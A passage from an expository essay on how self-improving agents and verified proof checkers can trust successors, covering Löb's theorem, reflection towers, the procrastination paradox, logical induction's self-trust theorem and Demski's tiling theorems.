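Harrison also doubted that verifying a new checker would be easier than making it produce proofs. Proving an algorithm correct does not prove that the code a computer runs is correct, and in 1995 he knew of no substantial example of a theorem prover whose running code had been proved correct. Milawa and Jitawa together are such an example, although they took years of work.

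Harrison, who later sat on Davis's thesis committee, had asked for evidence that full proofs can become unmanageable. The second lemma in the table seems to provide it, but I don't think it settles the matter, because the size of Milawa's proofs is partly due to its design. Milawa has to store a Level 1 proof in full, while an LCF-style prover can discard each step once the kernel has carried it out. Milawa's basic rules also make proofs unusually long, and Davis came to regard choosing that style of logic as a mistake. Harrison had already warned that adding rules to an artificially limited logic always makes proofs much shorter, so the reduction is little evidence about provers with better rules.

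A fairer comparison would use a prover already designed to be efficient. Davis mentions such a comparison by Amine Chaieb and Tobias Nipkow, who verified a procedure for arithmetic with addition but no general multiplication in the LCF-style prover Isabelle/HOL. The procedure was reportedly 200 times faster than an equivalent program that produced full proofs. This is much more than Harrison's factor of 40, though it is for one specialized task. However, HOL4, which is also an LCF-style prover, was able to carry out the whole verification of Milawa's kernel and Jitawa.

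Harrison's argument is also weaker for a self-improving program than for human users. He observed that users spend most of their time on a proof thinking, so a slow kernel hardly matters, but he admitted that this has less force for automatic provers. A program that checks thousands of candidate components a day might well spend much of its time on checking. Even so, it would make sense for the four-part program to begin with a new checker that outputs full proofs, and to take on the obligation only when those proofs become too large or too slow to check.

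### Candle, Lean4Lean and MetaCoq

More recent projects have verified, or begun to verify, checkers for logics that many more people use. Unlike Milawa, they verify a separate checker and don't install it in a running system, but each checker could replace an existing one for the same logic. The projects differ in what they prove and what they have to assume.

In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues presented Candle, a verified version of Harrison's small LCF-style prover HOL Light. Candle runs on the verified CakeML compiler. Its correctness theorem, proved in HOL4, is that every theorem its machine code outputs is valid in higher-order logic. Like the 2015 theorem about Milawa, this concerns truth as well as provability. HOL4 uses essentially the same logic as HOL Light, so it can't prove this without the added assumption that there is a universe of sets large enough to interpret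 the logic.

Mario Carneiro's Lean4Lean is a checker for Lean, written in Lean. In 2024 he reported that it could check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and that it ran 20 to 50 percent slower than Lean's official kernel. He had started to formalize Lean's logic and relate the checker to it, but he didn't yet have a complete proof of correctness. Lean4Lean was therefore useful as an independent check on the kernel, but a program that required such a proof before replacing its checker could not have installed it. Lean's developers have also not planned for users to replace the kernel. In the online discussion *verified compiler* (Paulino, 2022), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says that users cannot extend the kernel and that there are no plans to extend the language it accepts.

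MetaCoq, now called MetaRocq, comes closest to meeting the obligation stated above. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote a checker for a large part of Rocq's logic and proved in Rocq that it accepts a proof exactly when the formal rules allow it. The full account appeared in 2025. It leaves out some features of Rocq, including modules, which programmers use to organize large developments. It also assumes *normalization*, which means that every computation the logic permits eventually stops.

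Milawa's fidelity proofs needed no such assumption. MetaCoq needs it because Rocq's rules treat two expressions as interchangeable when they compute to the same result. A checker has to run those computations to apply the rules, and without normalization it might run forever. Normalization would imply that Rocq's full logic is consistent, so by Gödel's second theorem Rocq cannot prove normalization for that logic. A designer who only needs to meet the obligation could probably avoid the assumption by having the checker reject any proof that takes more than a fixed number of steps to check. The checker would then always halt. It might reject some valid proofs, but the obligation allows that.

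## Moving to a stronger logic

Replacements that keep the same logic never let the four-part program prove anything new, so it may need a checker for a theory that proves more than T. It might also start a successor and try to prove "true conclusions", so that it can rely on whatever the successor proves about the archive. T cannot justify either step. The usual remedy is to have the parent and successor use different theories, one with axioms stating that the other's theorems are true.

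### A tower of theories

Let T₀ be a theory such as PA. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the reflection principle for T₀, let T₂ be T₁ plus the reflection principle for T₁, and so on. The new axioms of Tₙ₊₁ are the sentences □ₙφ → φ, where □ₙφ means "Tₙ proves φ", along with versions that contain a variable, such as "for every act b, if Tₙ proves that b leads to G, then b leads to G". Logicians call the principle *uniform* if it includes the versions with a variable and *local* otherwise.

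T₁ proves that T₀ is consistent, because one of its axioms is that if T₀ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the theorem limits what T₁ proves about □₁, and the new axioms are about □₀. If the parent in the archive example reasons in T₁ and the successor in T₀, the missing line of the derivation is an axiom of T₁, so the parent can prove that starting the successor leads to G.

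If T₀ is sound, all the new axioms are true, so T₁ and every later theory in the tower are sound too. But T₀ being consistent does not guarantee that T₁ is. For example, if T₀ is PA + "PA is inconsistent", it proves □₀(0 = 1), so the new axiom □₀(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 makes T₁ inconsistent.

### Going down the tower

Suppose the first agent reasons in T₃. It can approve a successor that reasons in T₂, T₁ or T₀, since T₃ includes the reflection principles for all of these. If it chooses T₂, the successor can approve an agent in T₁, and that agent can approve one in T₀. After three handovers, the agent in T₀ has no reflection principle left, so it cannot approve another agent that reasons in T₀. It can still replace its sorting routine, and if T₀ is PA, it can approve a successor that uses only a fixed finite list of PA's axioms. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*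 (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives the same example starting from T₇, which allows seven rewrites.

Each successor can also prove fewer theorems than its parent, including some about ordinary programs. A *Goodstein sequence* starts with any number written in base 2, with the exponents in base 2 as well. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1, the next rewrites the result in base 3, replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it takes more than 10^100,000,000 steps to reach 0. Every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, but Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove this. PA does prove it for each starting number separately, and also proves that all these proofs exist. So if T₀ is PA, T₁ proves the general claim. A parent in T₁ could approve a component that runs any given Goodstein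 sequence to the end, while its successor in T₀ could not prove that the component always finishes.

Starting higher up postpones the problem. Let T(ω) be the theory with all the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. It proves the reflection principle for each Tₙ, but not for itself. An agent in T(ω) must therefore choose a number n at the first handover, and if it chooses 1,000, its successors can make 1,000 more. The tower can continue past T(ω) using *ordinals*, which extend the counting numbers with ω, ω + 1, ω + 2, and eventually ω·2. An agent in T(ω·2) can choose one number now and leave a later successor in T(ω) to choose another. But every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, so the handovers always end.

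The tower is less useful to a Gödel machine, which must prove that a rewrite is better than keeping its present software. The present software uses the machine's own theory, even if the proposed successor would use a weaker one. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the machine cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. If it is, the present software could "prove" that any rewrite was worthwhile, and might by luck install the best one. The machine therefore cannot show that the proposed rewrite is strictly better unless it can prove that waiting would be harmful.

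### Harrison's proofs about HOL Light

In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, Harrison (2006) took two steps of this kind with HOL Light, a working theorem prover with a kernel of about 400 lines. Harrison notes that, by Gödel's second theorem, a consistency proof for a proof checker needs a logic that goes beyond the checker's own in at least some respects. Harrison used HOL Light for both proofs and changed the axioms.

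HOL has an axiom of infinity, which states that an infinite type exists. Harrison first used full HOL to prove that HOL without this axiom is consistent. He then added a new axiom to HOL and proved that full HOL is consistent.

Both proofs build a *model*, which interprets each type as a set so that every theorem is true of those sets. HOL can form a new type from the functions between two existing types, so for each set in the model, the model must also contain the set of all its subsets. Without the axiom of infinity, finite sets are enough, because a set with n elements has only 2ⁿ subsets. Full HOL has infinitely many numbers and can supply these sets. With the axiom of infinity, the model needs an infinite set, the set of all its subsets, the set of all subsets of that, and so on. Full HOL cannot prove that any one set is large enough to hold all of these, so Harrison added an axiom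 stating that one exists. The two proofs are otherwise the same.

The proofs won't convince someone who doubts HOL, but they are a good test for mistakes in the kernel's rules, because a rule that led from true statements to a false one would block the proof. Harrison verified a detailed but imperfect model of the kernel that omitted its mechanisms for adding definitions. Kumar and others later formalized HOL with definitions. Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach, in *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*, built on that work to prove consistency for a version of HOL in which one name can have different definitions for different types.

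### Going up the tower

Suppose the parent reasons in T₀ and its successor would reason in T₁. T₀ would have to prove □₁φ → φ. But T₀ can prove that every T₀-proof is also a T₁-proof, so it would then also prove □₀φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, T₀ can prove this only if it already proves φ.

A checker for T₁ also fails the weaker obligation for a same-logic replacement, which requires T₀ to prove that every theorem of T₁ has a T₀-proof. T₁ proves that T₀ is consistent, so T₀ would prove that it proves its own consistency. Because T₀ can also carry out the proof of Gödel's second theorem, it would then prove its own inconsistency, which no Σ1-sound theory does.

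Each step up therefore needs an axiom that the old theory cannot justify. A designer who thinks T₀ is sound can justify the axiom herself, and might try to automate this reasoning with a rule such as "after every 100 replacements, add the reflection principle for the current theory". If she is right about T₀, the rule never adds a false axiom. But a program can list all the axioms that the rule will ever add, and adding them to T₀ gives T(ω). By adopting the rule, she accepts T(ω) from the start, and Löb's theorem applies to T(ω) too.

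She could let the rule continue through the ordinals. Alan Turing studied this idea in 1939. He proved that for any true statement that a checkable condition holds for every number, some description of the stage T(ω + 1) gives a theory that proves the statement. Goldbach's conjecture has this form, so if it is true, a theory one step beyond T(ω) proves it.

The method shows why this is less useful than it sounds. A machine can only use an infinite stage through a program that lists its axioms, and many different programs list the same axioms. For Goldbach's conjecture, a suitable program works as follows:

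1. The program lists the axioms of a theory U, beginning with those of T₀. At step n, it checks whether every even number from 4 to 2n is the sum of two primes.
2. If so, it adds the axioms of Tₙ to the list.
3. If not, it adds the sentence "U is consistent". The program can refer to its own list in the same way that Löb's sentence refers to itself.
4. Let U′ be U plus its reflection principle. U′ proves that U is consistent.
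5. U′ also proves that if Goldbach's conjecture were false, "U is consistent" would be an axiom of U, and U would be inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. So U′ proves Goldbach's conjecture.

If Goldbach's conjecture is true, U has exactly the axioms of T(ω), and U′ is a next stage after it. If the conjecture is false, U′ is inconsistent and therefore still proves the conjecture. To know that U′ is safe to use, the designer must already know that the conjecture is true.

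In 1962 Solomon Feferman proved that a tower built with uniform reflection can reach every true sentence of arithmetic, while one built with local reflection misses some. His result depends on choosing the right descriptions of infinite stages, and no program can list exactly the descriptions that correspond to genuine ordinals. A program that listed only some of them, without mistakes, would give the designer another sound theory with a checkable list of axioms, and that theory could not prove its own reflection principle either.

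### The procrastination paradox

An axiom that let an agent trust any successor with the same theory would make the theory inconsistent. The procrastination paradox, which Yudkowsky described in 2013, shows how such trust can also lead to a bad decision.

Suppose an agent's only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, on any day. Each day it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, an identical agent faces the same choice the next day. The agent leaves the button alone if it can prove that somebody will press it later, and otherwise presses it. In the version that Fallenstein and Soares give, the agent reasons roughly as follows:

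1. Suppose I do nothing today.
2. Tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have a proof that somebody will press it later.
3. If it presses the button, the goal is achieved.
4. If it has a proof, then what it has proved is true, so somebody will press the button later.
5. Either way, somebody will press the button, so I can leave it alone today.

Every agent reasons this way, so none ever presses the button. Step 4 uses the reflection principle for the agent's own theory, but an agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard form of set theory, has no such principle. If ZFC is sound, the agent finds no proof that a later agent will act, so it presses the button on the first day. In Fallenstein and Soares's view, the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC avoids the paradox, and any way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

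A finite tower only delays the button press. If the first agent reasons in T₃, it can leave the button to an agent in T₂, which can leave it to one in T₁, which can leave it to one in T₀. The agent in T₀ can't carry out step 4, so it presses the button on the fourth day.

No infinite sequence of sound theories can let each of these agents fully trust its successor. Suppose the agents use theories R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on, and each theory proves the full reflection principle for the next. Each agent can then use step 4, so each theory proves that somebody will press the button, even though nobody does. The theories may be consistent, but none of them is sound, because they have all proved something false.

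### Infinite descending sequences

The simplest attempt at such a chain defines Rₙ as PA plus the reflection principle for Rₙ₊₁. This looks circular because every theory refers to the next and there is no last one. In *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, Stiennon reports a proof by Will Sawin, with contributions from Fallenstein, that exactly one sequence of theories satisfies a definition of this kind.

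The theories in this sequence are inconsistent. R₀ proves that raising every index by one turns an R₀-proof into an R₁-proof of the same statement about numbers. Since R₀ has the reflection principle for R₁, it therefore proves its own reflection principle.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff blocked this argument in 2013 by adding a condition, ψ(n), that n does not code a ZFC-proof of a contradiction. In the new axioms of Rₙ, ψ(n) implies that what Rₙ₊₁ proves is true. If ZFC is consistent, PA can confirm ψ(n) for each particular n by calculation, so every theory can still use its reflection principle. But PA cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for all n, so R₀ can no longer show that raising the indices always works. These theories are consistent but unsound, as expected from the button argument, and R₀ even proves that ZFC is inconsistent.

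At a workshop in December 2013, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein found a sound sequence, described by Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*. They weakened the axiom so that it mentions only consistency:

Rₙ = PA + (ψ(n) → "Rₙ₊₁ is consistent")

The argument that R₀ is consistent if ZFC is has three steps:

1. Work in ZFC, and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest code of a contradiction. Then ψ(n) is false, so the extra axiom of Rₙ adds nothing and Rₙ is equivalent to PA. Rₙ₋₁ is equivalent to PA + "PA is consistent", and so on down to R₀. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent.
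2. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, then R₀ is consistent. In other words, if R₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent.
3. Now suppose that R₀ really is inconsistent. ZFC can verify the contradiction by calculation, so by step 2 it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC is then inconsistent.

The later theories are consistent too, because if Rₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Rₙ would prove both that Rₙ₊₁ is inconsistent and that it is consistent. All the extra axioms are therefore true, and the theories are sound.

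With this sequence, a parent can trust its successor's conclusions about goals of the form "at every time, a checkable condition holds", such as "nobody ever deletes the archive". If Rₙ₊₁ proved a false claim of this kind, it could also prove the counterexample by calculation and would be inconsistent, but Rₙ proves that Rₙ₊₁ is consistent. The theories get slightly weaker at every step, but Fallenstein shows that from some point on they all have the same *proof-theoretic ordinal*, a standard measure of strength.

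The sequence doesn't cover goals like "somebody presses the button someday", because no finite calculation can show that such a goal has failed. But it does cover some agents that maximize reward. Suppose each day's reward is between 0 and 1, and the reward on day t is weighted by 1/2ᵗ. Rewards after day 10 then add at most 1/1,024 to the total. Fallenstein and Soares use bounds like this to rewrite "this act is at least as good as the fallback" as a claim about finite totals that can be checked for each pair of cutoff days.

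Results in logic limit how far anyone can extend this approach. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, show that no program can list an infinite sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent, a stronger condition than consistency. For sequences that no ordinary program can list, whether one exists depends partly on how one presents the sequence. *An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis* (2021) covers theories about sets of numbers that are sound for statements of the form "for every set of numbers, …". If such theories are sufficiently strong, there is no infinite sequence of them in which each proves that the next is sound in this sense, whether or not a program can list the sequence.

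### Parametric polymorphism

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also describes *parametric polymorphism*, which lets parent and successor use the same theory. The theory, here called P, is PA plus a new symbol κ for some natural number. P has no axiom that fixes the value of κ, but it has this one for every formula φ:

If κ > 0 and P proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

P is sound whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are true because their condition fails. Suppose they are all true when κ is n. Then φ(n) holds for every theorem φ(κ) of P. This is the content of the new axioms when κ is n + 1, so they are true in that case too. By induction, the axioms are true for every value of κ.

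In the archive example, the goal becomes "the archive stays intact for κ days". The parent can see that the archive is safe today and that the successor will take over tomorrow. The successor will act only if P proves that its act keeps the archive intact for κ days. If κ is 0, the goal is trivially met. If κ is more than 0, the parent can use the new axiom to conclude that the successor will keep the archive intact for κ − 1 days, and adding today gives κ days. The parent can therefore approve the successor, which can approve its own successor in the same way. Since P's theorems hold for every value of κ, the designer can conclude that the archive stays intact for any number of days.

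This works only if the goal splits into separate time steps. PA already proves every theorem of P that doesn't mention κ, because replacing κ with 0 throughout the theorem's proof makes every new axiom trivial. The goal "somebody presses the button someday" doesn't mention κ, so P gives an agent no new reason to leave the button to its successor.

In Fallenstein's transfinite version, κ can be an ordinal. This lets an agent have a goal such as "press the button before the countdown ends" without fixing the number of days at the start. The agent can delay that choice, but not forever. If the countdown begins at ω, for example, the agent must choose a finite number at its first step, and the number then falls by at least one at each step. The designer has to know that the countdown uses genuine ordinals and must therefore end, the same kind of judgement that Turing's tower requires. Open-ended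 goals with no countdown are still hard to express.

### Model polymorphism in HOL

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a related idea in a working theorem prover, building on their reflection principle for HOL. The principle's large-cardinal assumption lets them build a model of HOL within HOL, in which every theorem of HOL is true. But "φ is true in the model" is a statement about sets that represent numbers, lists and so on, while φ itself is about HOL's own numbers and lists. An algorithm uses a general correspondence between HOL's values and the sets that represent them to prove, for a given φ, that the two statements are equivalent.

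*Model polymorphism* extends this principle with a number t, which plays a role similar to κ's. Roughly, the successor proves its claim on the assumption that t large cardinals are available. The parent assumes one more, uses it to build a model in which the successor's assumption holds, and concludes that the claim is true. For this to work at every t, Fallenstein and Kumar assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. HOL cannot prove that these exist, so a designer who uses the method has to accept a much stronger assumption about sets than HOL needs.

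The implementation was harder than the theory had suggested. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the most important unexpected difficulty came from HOL's polymorphism, which allows one theorem, such as "reversing a list twice gives back the same list", to cover lists of any type. Fallenstein and Kumar had built only the logic for an agent to use, and next aimed to develop toy models of agents in HOL.

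### Other ways around the theorem

An agent can also avoid the contradiction by knowing less about itself. *Self-referential theories* (2020) explains that an idealized machine that knows only truths and can do arithmetic cannot know both that it is truthful and what its own code is. William Reinhardt conjectured, and Timothy Carlson proved, that such a machine can know that it is truthful and that it has some code, as long as it doesn't know which. This condition is awkward for a self-improving program, since a parent that inspects an exact copy of itself before starting it can read its own code.

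Bak, in *On the Löbian obstacle*, objects that MIRI's work considers only systems at least as strong as PA. He suggests agents that all trust a single system in which every computation must finish, such as Jean-Yves Girard's System F, and proposes looking for systems of this kind that are practical for programming and prove their own consistency. Such a system could establish its consistency by proving that all its computations finish, but, like Rocq, it may be unable to prove that. Bak says it isn't clear to him that the agents' system has to prove its own consistency. Without that requirement, his proposal is close to Chlipala's single deduction system, and the designer, rather than the agents, has to judge that the system is sound.

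## Trusting a successor by probability instead of proof

All the methods so far require the parent to prove something about its successor. A parent that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements could accept less than a proof, such as 99% confidence that whatever its successor concludes about the archive is true. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

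The proof breaks if □φ means "φ has probability at least 0.9". If φ → χ and φ each have probability 0.9, χ may have a probability of only 0.8, because either of them could be false. So D2 is false, and the derivation stops at line 4, as it did for random testing. This removes one argument that self-trust is impossible, but it doesn't show that a system can consistently trust its own probabilities.

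### Certainty about one's own probabilities

In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász added a symbol P to the language of a theory, to stand for the probability of each sentence. They call an assignment of probabilities *coherent* if it follows the usual laws of probability and gives probability 1 to everything the theory proves. They also wanted the assignment to satisfy a reflection condition, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

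If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

If φ has probability 0.7, for example, the assignment must give probability 1 to the statement that φ's probability lies between 0.699 and 0.701, and the same holds for any closer bounds on either side of 0.7. It doesn't have to give probability 1 to the statement that φ's probability is exactly 0.7. Christiano and his coauthors proved that every consistent theory has a coherent assignment that satisfies this condition.

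An assignment can satisfy the condition even for a liar-type sentence G, equivalent to "P(G) < 1/2", but only if P(G) is exactly 1/2. If P(G) were 0.4, the assignment would have to give probability 1 to "P(G) < 1/2", and therefore to G. If P(G) were 0.6, it would have to give probability 1 to "P(G) > 1/2", and therefore probability 0 to G. When P(G) is 1/2, the condition requires probability 1 for the claim that P(G) is between 0.49 and 0.51, and likewise for closer bounds, but it does not settle whether P(G) is below 1/2. The assignment can therefore give "P(G) < 1/2" probability 1/2, the same as G. Without the small margin, it would have to give probability 1 to "P(G) = 1/2", and therefore probability 0 to G, which contradicts P(G) = 1/2.

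The margin has a drawback, which we can see by replacing G with a sentence H equivalent to "P(H) < 1". The same reasoning rules out every value below 1, so P(H) = 1. The assignment then gives probability 1 to "P(H) < 1", which is false. The error is smaller than any positive number, since the assignment also gives probability 1 to the statements that P(H) is above 0.999, above 0.9999 and so on. But a gate that accepted every sentence that has probability 1 would accept a falsehood.

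The 2013 proof also shows only that a suitable assignment exists. Demski and his coauthors note that the framework is not computationally feasible, so a program could not use it to decide anything.

### The self-trust theorem of logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, describes an algorithm called a *logical inductor*, which a computer could run in principle. It works like a betting market. On each day n it sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for a contract that pays 1 if φ is true, and this price is its probability for φ. The traders are polynomial-time programs, and the inductor sets prices so that none of them can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the market kept underpricing true sentences of some easily recognized kind, a trader could make such profits by buying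 them, so the prices must eventually improve, often long before anybody finds proofs.

The authors' self-trust theorem relates the price on day n to the price on a later day f(n). For a sequence of sentences φₙ that a program can write down quickly, a fixed probability p and a small margin δ, it reads:

Eₙ[ 1(φₙ) · Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > p) ] ≳ p · Eₙ[ Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > p) ]

Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n, and 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Ind is 0 if the later price is at most p, rises steadily to 1 as the price goes from p to p + δ, and stays at 1 above that. The sign ≳ means the left side can fall short of the right only by an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows. In words, if the inductor supposes that its later price for φₙ will be above p, it now gives φₙ a probability of at least about p.

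The switch has to be gradual because of sentences like G. If φₙ is equivalent to "the later price of φₙ is at most 1/2", then φₙ is false whenever that price is above 1/2, and the theorem would fail with a sharp switch. A gradual switch avoids this because the price settles so close to 1/2 that the switch stays near 0, and both sides of the inequality go to 0.

Suppose an agent is considering a new scheduler, and φ is the claim that it meets its specification. The agent expects its estimate after another week of computation to be 0.9 with probability 0.5, 0.6 with probability 0.3, and 0.1 with probability 0.2. If it trusts these later estimates, its estimate today should be their average:

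0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.65

With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, only the estimate of 0.9 turns the switch on. The inequality holds because its left side is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and its right side is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. It would fail if the agent thought φ was true in only 60% of the cases where its later estimate is 0.9.

Suppose a correct scheduler is worth 1 and a faulty one is worth −2. Installing it today has an expected value of 0.65 − 2 × 0.35 = −0.05, so the agent shouldn't do it. If the agent waits a week and installs the scheduler only if the estimate is 0.9, the expected value is 0.5 × (0.9 − 2 × 0.1) = 0.35. Unless the delay loses more than 0.35 in value, the agent should let its later self decide.

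The agent trusts its later estimate of φ although it now gives φ a probability of only 0.65, so the Löbian obstacle is much weaker here. But the theorem describes the limit and doesn't specify a day after which the inequality is close to true. Demski and his coauthors point out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The theorem also compares prices set by one algorithm on different days, so it doesn't cover a successor that forms beliefs differently. In effect, the inductor itself is a part of the system that never changes.

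The theorem also doesn't justify building a successor, because that is a decision, not a belief. To decide, the agent has to compare the utility of acting itself with the utility of letting another program X choose the actions from day t to day f(t). Logical inductors handle such comparisons best when actions in the distant future have little effect on total utility, but then the choice of X also has little effect when t is large. With rewards weighted by 1/2ᵗ as before, the days after day 20 add less than one millionth to the total, so a program that deletes the archive on day 21 still counts as almost as good as the agent acting itself. A useful theorem must rescale utility so that the remaining days still count. The actions may also take too long to compute, in which case the traders can't work out which sentence to bet on and nothing corrects a wrong price.

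### Demski's tiling theorems

Abram Demski approaches this problem in terms of decisions. In his 2024 draft *Understanding Trust* (often cited as DHR25), one agent trusts another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The two may be the same agent at different times. A property tiles if earlier versions of an agent trust later ones to keep it.

The agents in the paper follow *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent responds to each observation in the way that looked best before the observation. Suppose somebody who can predict the agent perfectly flips a fair coin. On heads, he asks the agent for $10. On tails, he gives it $100 if it would have paid on heads. Before the flip, being willing to pay is worth $45 on average. An ordinary agent would refuse to pay after seeing heads, so before the flip it has a reason to rewrite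 itself into an agent that would pay. An updateless agent has no such reason, because it would pay anyway.

Dai's second version, UDT 1.1, chooses its responses to all possible observations in one calculation. Demski and colleagues prove that it never strictly prefers to modify itself if only its outward behavior affects its utility. Their two-line proof is that a policy that includes a rewrite can't beat one that behaves the same way without it. But an agent that has already worked out all its future actions isn't trusting a successor, and the Vingean principle rules out such agents.

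An agent using UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time, which is more realistic but can go wrong. Suppose the agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased, and knows each time which try it is on. It gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it probably pressed red the first time, it will press red again. Such an agent might well want to rewrite itself, so a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude these cases. The simplest way is to assume that each act in a better policy always looks at least as good when judged on its own, but Demski and his coauthors reject this because it assumes the trust that the theorem was supposed to explain.

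Their main theorem uses five narrower assumptions:

- **Limited Self-Modification.** A rewrite changes the response to exactly one other observation, and cannot force a further rewrite.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** A rewrite is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it and then acting as it would have required.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** The agent values "whatever my calculation picks as the best later act" at least as highly as the act that really is best.
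- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the later act that looks best by itself is also the best partner for its act now.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it may not know which acts this leads to.

Suppose the agent could rewrite itself tonight so that it will install a certain scheduler tomorrow. The proof that it has no reason to do this goes as follows, with all values being the agent's own estimates:

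1. The rewrite is worth as much as pretending to rewrite tonight and installing the scheduler tomorrow. *This is Fine-Grained Fairness.*
2. That is worth no more than the best pair made up of an ordinary act tonight and any act tomorrow. *This follows from the meaning of "best".*
3. The best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary act tonight followed by "whatever tomorrow's half of the best pair turns out to be". *This is Faith in Joint Argmax.*
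4. Tomorrow's half of the best pair is whatever act looks best tomorrow by itself. *This is Action Coordination.*
5. The agent is certain that it will do whatever looks best tomorrow, so the rewrite is worth no more than the best ordinary act tonight. *This is Knowledge of Decision Procedure.*

The argument refers to tomorrow's action only as "whatever looks best", so the agent never has to predict it. Demski and his coauthors compare line 3, the weak point, to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. They present their theorems as sketches, and note that the nested estimates in lines 3 and 4 require a probability assignment that covers statements about itself.

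For the four-part program, a bigger limitation is that the model ignores the resources that computation uses. Its policies map observations directly to actions, so it can't represent the benefit of a checker that produces the same results faster. The theorem gives conditions under which an agent will choose not to modify itself, but the program requires conditions under which it can safely accept an improvement.

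Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops the separate class of rewrites that always work. According to his *Understanding Trust Project Update*, any act may now have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. He calls this an incremental improvement. In *Coherent Care*, he writes that he is still trying to narrow his ideas to an achievable next theorem.

### When the agent knows its later choices only approximately

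An unsigned note on the website of an alignment researcher called Ed, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, replaces the exact assumptions behind lines 3, 4 and 5 with approximate ones. If utility runs from 0 to 1, the result is:

value of the rewrite ≤ value of the best ordinary act + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃

Here ε₁ is how much the agent undervalues its own later choice. The other two errors are calculated from the probability that the best later act differs depending on whether the agent considers it alone or in a pair, and the probability that the agent fails to choose its best act. The errors add up, so if they are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01, a rewrite can look better than the best ordinary act by at most 0.06.

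The note then gives conditions under which the errors average out to zero over time, for an agent that learns from experience which acts pay off. One version assumes that tonight's act carries no information about tomorrow's, that one act tonight is best whatever happens tomorrow, and that this best act is not a rewrite. The last premise nearly assumes the conclusion, and the theorem mostly adds that the agent's estimates will come to agree with it. The other version avoids these premises but requires the agent to try every pair of acts infinitely often, though more and more rarely, and each pair to have a constant average reward. If one of the acts is deleting the archive, the agent has to try that too, and later rewards are unlikely to stay the same.

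An average error that goes to zero is also a weak guarantee for rewrites, because a single bad rewrite may be permanent. Suppose the error is 1 on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0 on all other days. After 10,000 days, the average error is only 0.01 and keeps falling toward zero, but there have been 100 bad days and there will always be more. The note also assumes that parent and successor share one logical inductor, and leaves open the case where the successor has its own.

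### Trust over a bounded horizon

A designer might ask only that the successor be reliable for a fixed number of steps, with a stated chance of error, rather than indefinitely. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) supports part of this idea. It considers a gate that tries to verify proposed modifications, and attributes the gate's failure to self-reference. Better measures of quality cannot fix this, but restricting the computation can, for example by allowing only a finite set of proposals and a bounded evaluation of each. Such a gate could run every candidate for a million steps, but the results would not show how any candidate behaves after that.

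Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, construct a program that simulates and modifies its own code. They prove that it can modify itself completely, that no general procedure can decide whether a modification is an improvement, and that their construction is equivalent, in a sense they define, to a Gödel machine. None of these results gives a probability that a successor's conclusions are true. Because of the equivalence, the construction has the Gödel machine's optimality guarantee, which depends on the axioms being true. Their claim that language models must cross a threshold of introspection to keep improving themselves is a hypothesis, and they say that the recursion theorem alone does not show that current models fall short of it.

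Approximate trust over a bounded horizon also weakens with each handover. Suppose each handover has a 0.1% chance of letting in a bad successor, given that all the earlier successors were good. The chance of at least one bad successor is about 10% after 100 handovers and 63% after 1,000. To keep the total below 1% forever, the designer could allow 0.5% for the first handover, 0.25% for the second, and keep halving. By the twentieth, the allowance is below one in 100 million. Each parent also estimates the risk of its own successor, so the first agent has to rely on later agents' estimates. The self-trust theorem supports that reliance only if all the agents share one inductor, and only in the limit.

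## Accepting replacements on test results

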